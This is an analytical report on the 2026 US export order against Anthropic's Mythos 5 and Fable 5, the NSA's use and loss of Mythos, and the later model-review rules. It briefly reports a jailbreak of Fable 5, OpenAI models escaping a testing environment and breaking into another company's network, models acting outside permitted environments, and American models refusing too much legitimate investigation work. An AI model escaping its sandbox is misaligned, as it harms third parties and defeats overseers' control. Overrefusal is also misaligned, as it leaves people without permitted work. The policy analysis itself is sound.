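Several news sites nevertheless attributed the order to what Mythos had done at the NSA. Tom's Hardware wrote that the quotation from Rudd "now appears to supply the missing context," and it-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* said the test was "being cited as a key trigger." Defence Industry Europe also presented the restrictions as a response to the tests, though it mentioned that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix a problem. Security Affairs gave both explanations in one article.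 The summary said the NSA breach prompted the shutdown, while the main text said the order came after the discovery of a jailbreak.

The main argument for the link is that Lutnick sent his letter on June 12, the day after Warner's remark. Tom's Hardware and it-daily make the connection look closer by dating the test itself to June 11, though it was probably weeks old by then. The government's own agencies had run the test, so the date of Warner's remark is little evidence of when officials learned the result. Jassy's call, also on June 11, explains the timing much better.

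The government's actions before June 12 also count against the claim. The NSA had been using Mythos since April, so officials had weeks to stop foreigners from using the model if the results had alarmed them enough. Instead they approved a long list of new Glasswing members, many of them foreign, and apparently raised no objection to Fable 5. The order also covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although the NSA had more likely tested Mythos Preview. Parts of the NSA lost access too, which would be odd if the order had been designed around the agency's findings.

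Three possible causes fit the order's features to different degrees.

| Feature of the order | Amazon's jailbreak report | Worry about foreign access to Mythos | The NSA's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued on June 12 | Good fit: Jassy called on June 11 | Partial: the dispute was about two weeks old | Poor: the test was probably weeks old |
| Covered Fable 5 | Good | Good: foreign customers could use it | Partial: same underlying model as Mythos 5 |
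| Covered Mythos 5 | Partial: the jailbreak was of Fable 5 | Good | Partial: probably not the version tested |
| Did not name Mythos Preview | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Barred only foreign nationals | Partial: Americans could use a jailbreak too | Good | Partial: foreign spies could use such a model |

Amazon's report explains why the order was issued on June 12 and why it covered Fable 5. The earlier quarrel over foreign access helps explain why it also covered Mythos 5. The NSA's test isn't needed to explain the order's date or which models it covered.

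No official has publicly connected the test with the order. The Associated Press described both in one article on June 23 without suggesting that one caused the other. Even Warner, in an August letter with four colleagues, attributed the order to a security concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner). Official silence alone is weak evidence that the test didn't cause the order, since the government might well hide a motive that involved flaws in its classified networks. It is stronger evidence here because officials gave reporters a detailed account of a different cause.

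Two pieces of evidence suggest that the test could still have influenced the order indirectly. On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's "national security apparatus is hardened," perhaps within a few weeks. Someone who knew that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems could easily have said this, because the flaws would have needed repair. But anyone who had read the published research on Mythos might have wanted the same thing.

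The Post reported that the NSA wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If the report is correct, the agency's experience with Mythos may have shaped its view, but the Post tied the agency's concern to the growing list of foreign users, not to a test. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the report relied on anonymous sources and that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. His ownership is relevant because Amazon's call looks less decisive if the controls were coming anyway. There is no sign that it affected the reporting, but other evidence would help.

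The test probably did not trigger the order. It may have made some officials more willing to issue it, but nobody with direct knowledge has said so.

### Security experts and allied governments

More than 100 security experts, including leaders from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. They argued that it was dangerous to take away the best tools for cyber defense "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing rapidly.

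Their case has some tension, because they also said that Mythos was not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models are nearly as good, both defenders and attackers lose little when Mythos disappears, so the order would have done harm without much benefit. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for different reasons. It maintains that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model, and that Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities out of the public's hands. The government could accept Anthropic's description of Mythos and doubt the safeguards, which is roughly what it did.

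The order made no exception for allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. Gartner, a technology research firm, said it was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* reports that South Korean companies had joined Glasswing only about ten days before the order and had not yet put the model to practical use.

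Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight." Many of these politicians already wanted more technology made at home, and the order gave them another argument for it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models could be an attractive backup for some purposes, but that no country came close to the United States in building data centers or making chips. In response to the criticism, a White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that also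 affected allies.

Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. From June 12, the institute needed a license to use the model because it was a foreign body. It does not seem to have said publicly how much work it lost. But the order shut out one of the few organizations with recent experience of testing these safeguards, just when the government needed reliable judgments of how serious the jailbreak was. Chatham House argues that barring foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

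Allies also waited longer than Americans. The June 26 approval covered only US organizations. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when Glasswing's international partners could get Mythos 5.

### The legal dispute and the government's best case

The Commerce Department has long used "is-informed" letters to tell companies privately that they need a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department has sent them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Applying one to a chatbot with customers around the world was new.

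Critics said the cited rules did not fit the order well. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Commerce relied partly on a regulation covering military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground." He told Fortune that the legal authorities cited in the letter were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly when users send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it.

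The digital-rights group EFF raised First Amendment concerns. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. EFF acknowledges that AI models raise new questions, so the encryption cases would not automatically decide this one. The R Street Institute, which favors limited regulation, objected on practical grounds that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This objection is more convincing for downloadable models than for Mythos, which runs on servers where Anthropic can cut off access, as it did within hours.

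Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objected that the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not from the government, and that the company could not have known the rule in advance. He also argued that if advanced cyber abilities justified the restriction, other companies should have received letters too. An official had told Axios that no other model met the standard set by Mythos. This is a reasonable answer if the government was concerned about the full ability of the underlying model, but a much weaker one if it was concerned about what Amazon's researchers had obtained, since Anthropic found that other models could do the same.

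Some lawyers thought the government had a respectable case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, as the export attorney Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. They are meant for technology such as a leading AI model with both civilian and military uses.

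The practical argument for acting quickly is stronger than the legal one. Anthropic itself had considered Mythos too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Then one of its largest investors reported a way around those safeguards, and other companies also called. Officials could not tell within hours whether the gap was narrow or would soon widen, and Anthropic would not pause the model while they found out. A wrongful shutdown would leave customers without service for some weeks, while a foreign intelligence agency that used the model to break into a network could keep whatever it stole. Review of new models was voluntary under the administration's executive order, so export law may have been the fastest way to compel the company.

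This supports a short suspension better than it supports the order Commerce wrote. A temporary pause for all users would have addressed a jailbreak that Americans could use as easily as foreigners, and officials could have made exceptions for allied testers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the order before Lutnick withdrew it, so the government could try the same approach again.

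## How the NSA lost access to Mythos

The June 12 order was meant to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, but it also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos, which the agency was using to find software flaws. The agency's access had always been precarious. Its parent department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the NSA had used Mythos through an early-access program since April and, by May, with special permission from the White House.

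### How a Pentagon agency came to use Mythos

In mid-April the White House and Anthropic were discussing how federal agencies might use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On April 17 Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources expected the next talks to cover departments other than the Pentagon. Two days later Axios reported that the NSA already had the model, and that week it also reported that CISA, a civilian agency, did not.

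The NSA's use of Mythos was hard to reconcile with official policy. President Trump had given agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, according to California Telegraph, but the NSA was starting to use a new one. Government lawyers were also arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security.

One reason for the exception was a shortage of computer chips, according to a May article in The New York Times that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's secure cloud, which had too few of Nvidia's newest chips. The latest versions of ChatGPT needed those chips, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation, though less efficiently. To work around the shortage, Wiles authorized the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model.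 The agency could not easily have switched to OpenAI, because OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA. Mythos may therefore have been the most capable model the agency could run on its classified networks at the time.

### Anthropic's engineers inside the agency

In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) describes them as "forward-deployed," a term for software company staff sent to work alongside a customer. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for infiltrating networks in countries such as China or Iran.

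Summaries of the report differ on how far the NSA's offensive use of Mythos had gone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* presents it as already happening. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive operations.

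Curry's version fits later reporting better. In August the Times reported that the agency was testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). The NSA would be unlikely to announce that it had used Mythos to break into a foreign network, but the tests don't establish that it has, since they could involve looking for weaknesses from a distance or attacking a copy of a foreign system.

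Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) called the arrangement "legally murky" because the designation implies a ban on buying from Anthropic. It also said the company's stated reason for withholding Mythos conflicted with its quiet help for a spy agency. Anthropic could answer that it withheld the model from people likely to misuse it, and that hacking a foreign government breaks neither of the two contractual limits it had defended in its dispute with the Pentagon.

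Glasswing is a defensive program, so if the NSA was using Mythos against foreign networks, it probably had some other permission to do so. Different teams may therefore have had access to the model on different terms, which would help explain why only parts of the agency lost it.

### The cutoff in June

Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for all customers on the night of June 12, but some NSA analysts seem to have learned a week later that they would lose Mythos. Nextgov/FCW, a government technology publication, reported that they found out on a Friday, evidently June 19. The article, which Defense One also ran, relied on two anonymous people.

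If the analysts still had the model that week, they were probably not using Anthropic's commercial service. A copy on the government's classified cloud could have kept running after the company shut that service down, since Anthropic cannot turn off a model in a national security system. Someone in the government would have had to withdraw permission, and officials could easily have spent a week deciding whether the order required it. This is conjecture, and the notice may instead have been late.

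The order did not directly forbid the NSA from using Mythos 5, because the agency's employees must be US citizens. The NSA lost access either because of Anthropic's complete shutdown or because officials later took a similarly cautious view.

The loss was probably unintended. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that NSA officials took no part in the June 12 decision. The Washington Post, however, reported that the NSA had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Both reports could be right if the NSA argued in early June for the kind of measure that later cut off its own analysts, and other officials then wrote the order without consulting it.

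The official cited by Shashank Joshi was more specific, saying the red teams lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. This probably means that they used the model as participants in Anthropic's program, without a separate government contract, and so had no other agreement to rely on when Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 from the program's members.

### Whether all access ended

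Accounts of what the NSA lost differ somewhat. Joshi's official said that the red teams had lost "Mythos," apparently without naming a version. The Times reported that the agency had lost Mythos 5, according to California Telegraph. One of Nextgov/FCW's two sources said that some analysts were losing access, and the other said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The Next Web wrote on June 24 that the agency was authorized to keep using Mythos on classified networks, but this may refer to the permission Wiles gave before the order.

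Most of this is consistent if the agency lost Mythos 5 and some teams kept Mythos Preview. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so the agency is unlikely to have lost every version across all its teams.

It is unclear why the red teams would have lost Mythos Preview, which they had also received through Glasswing. Anthropic may have moved them to Mythos 5 after June 9, or government lawyers may have decided that the whole arrangement was in doubt. The official may also have used "Mythos" to mean only the newest version. If the red teams could go back to Mythos Preview, they lost little, because the two versions were about equally capable.

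### What the testers could no longer do

If a red team had lost every version of Mythos, it would still have had its list of findings, and the owners of the affected systems could still have fixed the confirmed flaws. But the team would have lost its fastest way to check the remaining findings, search new systems and test whether repairs had worked.

Suppose the testers had used Mythos to find 200 possible flaws before the cutoff and had confirmed 60 of them. If a specialist needs half a day to check each of the other 140 by hand, the backlog would take one person 70 working days, or a team of six about 12. That is a nuisance if the team regains access within a few weeks. The harm is greater if the team had planned to test many more networks that summer, because flaws it never looks for stay in place.

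The cutoff also hindered the government's wish to have its national security systems "hardened" before Mythos came back, because the red teams were doing part of that work.

Senior NSA officials later argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August. An official who had recently left the government said that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament." The NSA officials wanted to keep the tool, so they had reason to stress its value. The security specialists who opposed the June order did not consider Mythos uniquely good at such work, but they could choose among all the models on the market. The NSA could use only models that its contracts covered and its classified computers could run.

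### The classified contract

The NSA would have had more dependable access to Mythos under its own contract. In May, US officials said that Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified one. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it left out the "any lawful use" language the Defense Department had insisted on. It would also bar using the model on Americans' data. According to the officials, the spy agencies were comfortable with such limits because the law already restricts how they collect intelligence on Americans. The White House hoped to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

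The contract was unfinished when the June 12 order arrived. Two days later, the Times reported that White House and intelligence officials had been pushing it forward as a way out of the dispute. The contract would let the NSA use Anthropic's technology for intelligence analysis as well as for finding vulnerabilities. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, senior Pentagon officials still insisted that the company accept the same terms as its competitors.

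The Pentagon preferred to rely on those competitors. Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, told a Times reporter in May that the department had been wrong to depend so heavily on one AI company. Asked how Anthropic might regain favor, he answered, "not at the Department of War," using the administration's name for the Defense Department. By August, officials said other companies' models had replaced Claude on nearly all the military systems that had used it. One Pentagon official called the mandate to remove Anthropic's products absolute across the department, which formally includes the NSA.

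The policy was less firm in practice. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1, but within a month it told them to "stand by."

The June cutoff gives Michael's argument some support, since an agency with several suppliers can keep working when it loses one. But the interruption began with an order from the Commerce Department. The government could issue a similar order against any other AI company, so replacing Anthropic with a single competitor would have left the NSA just as exposed.

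### Access since the summer

The NSA had Mythos back by mid-August. The government's June 26 decision to restore Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organizations may have covered the agency, and the withdrawal of all controls on June 30 removed the remaining legal obstacle. No one seems to have reported when the analysts or the red teams regained access to it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), published on August 27, describes the loss as temporary.

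In August, officials told the Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defenses of the US military's computer networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The testing resembles what the red teams had been doing in the spring, so they or their colleagues had probably resumed that work.

It is not publicly known whether anyone signed the classified contract. Defense One wrote that the NSA had "carveouts." That word and "experimental" suggest exceptions to the ban more than a settled agreement, but the government could have signed a contract without announcing it. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling in favor of the designation made an ordinary contract harder. The NSA would presumably need an exemption, and no one has said publicly whether its earlier ones survived the ruling.

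The agency has said little about which models it uses. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27, but did not name any it had. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model for security tests. David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, did not single out a model either when he described plans for AI to help analysts sort through intercepted data (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

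The NSA probably has more models to choose from now than it did in June. That month, the White House directed defense and intelligence agencies to obtain advanced models from a range of suppliers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers in August. The service that provides them is approved for general government use, but that does not mean it runs on the NSA's classified networks.

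VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been in private talks with the administration since the summer. Those contacts make another abrupt loss of access less likely, but it is unclear from them whether the NSA's red teams still use Mythos.

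## Changes to testing rules and government defenses

The NSA's formal role in reviewing unreleased models comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, nine days before Warner spoke about Mythos. The recorded reasons for what the government did afterwards rarely include the flaws that Mythos found in classified systems, though much of it looks like a response to them.

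| Date in 2026 | Step | Reported reason | Link to the classified-systems test |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Alarm over Mythos Preview in April | None reported; the test may have come first |
| June 22 | Five Eyes warning | Rapid progress of AI models in general | None reported |
| August | Review of new models for the ability to enter classified systems | Executive Order 14409 | None reported, but the subject matches |
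| August 4 | Letter from Warner and four other senators | The June 12 order and a break-in by OpenAI's models | Not mentioned |
| September 29 | Voluntary accord with six companies | Break-ins by companies' models during tests | None reported |
| November 17 | Repair work that disrupted an NSA network | A vulnerability in PHP | Unknown who or what found the flaw |

### The June 2 order

In May, Trump scrapped a stricter draft of the order that would have required companies to submit their models for a safety review, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August. David Sacks and others had persuaded him that the draft's 90-day review was too strict and would help Chinese competitors. According to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks then secured a 30-day review and voluntary terms while others were pushing to make the review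 mandatory. These reports make Warner's claim to Bessent on June 3 that he had seen a stronger draft more credible, although Warner was talking about industry's role in cyber defense.

The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the review in stages. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Participation is voluntary for developers, who can ask whether a model they are still building will count, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early.

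Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to those trusted partners. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before public release, which could be much later. If a company planned to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2 under the order, but only from September 1 under JURIST's reading.

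The order does not let officials delay or block a model that does badly in the tests, and it rules out using the review provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. That limit applies only to those provisions, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export law ten days later.

Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the order to the alarm over Anthropic's April announcement. The order gave the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for classified and other systems, 30 days to make defending them a priority, and gave the defense secretary the same deadline for the Pentagon's systems. If Rudd had briefed Warner on the NSA's results by mid-May, as GovExec's report suggests, the White House may have known about them when it wrote these instructions. But the instructions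 could also have come from concern about Anthropic's published research, and they call only for "appropriate and expeditious action."

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies have to carry out the order with existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the vulnerability clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

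### The rules for reviewing new models

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the detailed rules for the review were ready but did not describe them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went over the rules with AI companies at the White House the next day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already sent in edits to a draft, according to a Politico report cited in Gioino (2026), *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

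The Philadelphia Inquirer's August article says officials called in leading developers that month, probably for the same meeting, and told them the review had two aims. New models should not help anyone build a biological weapon, and they should not be able to hack classified US systems or the links used to command nuclear forces.

The criterion about classified systems is the known policy most closely related to the June findings. The article does not connect the two, and the Pentagon was already paying to check that hostile AI could not crack its networks or nuclear codes. Still, the NSA's director decides which models the review covers, and his agency had seen what Mythos found, so the test may well have influenced the choice.

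The criterion will be hard to apply because the result would depend as much on the network as on the model. A model that got into a system in August might fail in December because the agency had since repaired the flaw. Reviewers could then call the model safe even though it had not changed and might still get into a system they had not tried.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the rules cover closed models (those whose developers do not publish their internal parameters) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The rules do not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who used it, and the company's own employees would have only limited access. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that many earlier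 proposals ignored companies' use of their own unreleased models.

The exemption for open models, which anyone can download and modify, immediately drew objections. One executive told the Times that it made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering including open models in the framework, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). This might not help with the models that worry US officials most, because many come from Chinese companies that have little reason to submit them to an American spy agency.

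Outsiders cannot check these accounts against the rules, which the White House had still not released on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order makes the benchmark tests secret but does not classify the rules, so many people expected to see the rules. An official replied that the White House did not have to share something with everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

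### The senators' letter and the September accord

On the day of the White House meeting, Warner and four other Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff) sent the administration nine questions, which Warner's office published. The senators asked what standards make a model a national security risk, which agencies decide, and under what law. They also asked whether an affected company can present technical evidence and appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that poses an unacceptable risk. In addition, they asked what authority officials have to request changes to a model while threatening export controls, and how officials record such requests.

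The letter doesn't mention the NSA's test, although Warner had made it famous. Its main examples are the June 12 order and an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. The senators use these examples to argue that unpredictable government intervention, and developers' overreaction to it, will drive customers to Chinese products. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that price and the freedom to customize Chinese models matter more, though he agreed that the unpredictability makes things worse.

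The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, but it is unclear whether they received one. The review rules were still unpublished a week after the deadline, so the senators' question about public standards still had no public answer.

The White House instead obtained a promise from the companies. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord described in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of checks: controls on each model, an internal team that verifies those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. It also says companies should ensure that their models do not hack systems "in unintended ways." That phrase would not cover the NSA's test, because the testers wanted Mythos to look for ways into the systems.

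Mascellino connects the wording to the testing incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding." Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility," according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Bills, hearings and the November elections

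Congress has also paid more attention to the companies' accidents than to the flaws in classified networks. In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in demanding records of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He called both companies' replies insufficient in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had not said how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its permitted environment.

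Several bills would change how the government tests models, but none is known to be based on the June findings. Warner's July bill, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closest, because he had used the NSA's experience to argue for the same policy. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian control. The Congressional Research Service lists bills that would require testing before release, including one from 2025, before Mythos existed.

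The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a hearing for December 10. The committee's notice, *Not If, But When*, lists the subjects as frontier AI, encryption risks and the country's readiness for a major incident. The witnesses are Rob Lee of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment; Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin; Tatyana Bolton of an industrial cybersecurity coalition; and Aya Ibrahim of AI Now. The notice does not mention Mythos, and none of the witnesses is from the NSA or Anthropic. Members may still raise the June findings, but these witnesses are unlikely to have inside knowledge of them.

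The hearing will be one of the last under Republican control. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over the committees in January 2027. By custom, the senior Democrat on each committee becomes its chair, so Warner would lead Senate Intelligence, Elizabeth Warren would lead Senate Banking, and Bennie Thompson would replace Garbarino at House Homeland Security. Chairs set the agenda, so Warner could call Rudd to a closed hearing about the test and press for an unclassified summary. Passing a testing law would be much harder, because Trump could veto it and has said companies should police themselves.

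### Mandatory or voluntary testing

Supporters of mandatory testing worry most that a company will refuse to be tested. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, complained that the June order still lets companies release powerful models. Defenders of the order can answer that the leading American developers have agreed to take part, so a legal requirement would change little now. That answer is least reassuring when a company is short of money or racing a rival, because it then has the most to lose from a month's delay.

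The Congressional Research Service warns that the current review could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the danger. A law could require developers to take part, but legislators could still write narrow criteria or allow too little time.

The White House argues that mandatory review would do harm. In a statement quoted by PBS, it said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation." According to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president made a similar case for working with companies instead of regulating them. Advocates of a mandate can reply that it need not cover all models or last 90 days, since Congress could require the same 30-day review of the same few models. The two sides would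 then disagree only about whether the government should be able to stop a release after a bad result.

Cooperation also has practical benefits. A developer may show more to an agency it trusts than to a regulator that can punish it, and the NSA obtained Mythos even though Anthropic had no legal duty to provide it. But the June 12 order weakened that trust, because a company that volunteers an alarming result now has to consider that officials might restrict its product. A statute could protect such a company by limiting how agencies use what they learn.

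Some opponents of regulation doubt that the review is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. If he is right, companies already bear much of the burden of a mandate without the published standards and appeals that a law could provide. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary terms but thought they were too vague about how officials led by the NSA's director would choose models for scrutiny.

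Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger rules, also objects to the secrecy. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote. The administration could answer much of this criticism by publishing the rules and keeping only the test problems secret, without making anything mandatory.

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the oversight so that people can see and question it. That seems workable for most risks. But the NSA has a clear advantage on one criterion, whether a model could break into classified systems, because judging that requires access to them.

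Neither approach offers much protection from a foreign model that anyone can download. Testing models before release may give defenders time, but they still have to repair their systems.

### The Five Eyes warning and CISA

The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies made a similar point on June 22. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they wrote that AI models would transform both attack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reports that the agencies expected the leading models' hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, even if companies tried to restrict them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, gives leaders the conventional advice to get the basics right and act quickly instead of collecting tools.

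David Imbordino of the NSA signed the statement, and his agency's experience with Mythos may have shaped his view, but the agencies cited no secret evidence. Defense One reported the warning and the Mythos story in one article but did not say that one led to the other. The statement came out the day after the "NSA confirms" posts spread on X, but it was probably already in preparation, since five governments are unlikely to have agreed on a text that fast.

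The other American signatory was Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA was poorly placed to act on the warning. Axios reported in April that it had lost more than a third of its workforce and faced a proposed budget cut of up to $707 million. CISA had no access to Mythos then and reportedly lacked full access in May. It probably had at least limited access by late June, when The Next Web listed it among the agencies testing the model. Its access since then is unclear.

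Executive Order 14409 nevertheless gave CISA the job of making such tools available, where appropriate, to government agencies and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury, not CISA, leads the new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why. Mullin answered that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain and that the two departments would work together, according to FedScoop.

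### Repairing the flaws

There are no public figures on how many of the flaws in classified systems the agencies have repaired. The best sign that the work was under way is that NSA officials had argued by August that patching the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. The deadlines in the June order passed on July 2, but an agency could meet them by making defense a priority, even with most of the flaws still in place.

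Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI gives an idea of the likely delay. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% therefore had a recorded fix, though the true share may be higher if the ledger is out of date. Even so, the count is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that checking and repairing flaws had become the slow part of the work.

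Part of this backlog also affects classified networks. When a flaw is in commercial or open-source software, an agency usually has to wait for the maintainers to release a fix, then test it and transfer it to the air-gapped network. The agency can fix a bad password or an insecure setting itself within minutes. The officials have not disclosed what share of the flaws Mythos found were of each kind, which would largely determine how long the repairs took.

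Repairs can also cause problems. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton blamed maintenance affecting PHP for the November outage on the NSA's internal network, and a source familiar with the outage told Matishak that this explanation was correct. The network appeared to be working normally by November 20, according to people cited in DiMolfetta (2026), *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

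Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, found it too coincidental that the outage came within days of failures at Microsoft, banks and the air traffic system. He asked for a red team of intelligence professionals to look for a common cause and report by December 1. The same day, Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee that the outages were separate, came from maintenance and technical changes, and were not "a coordinated or state-sponsored attack."

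His answer did not settle whether AI was involved, since it was still unknown who or what had found the PHP flaw. The outage helps explain why administrators sometimes postpone repairs on a network that thousands of people need every day, even though the flaw stays open while they wait.
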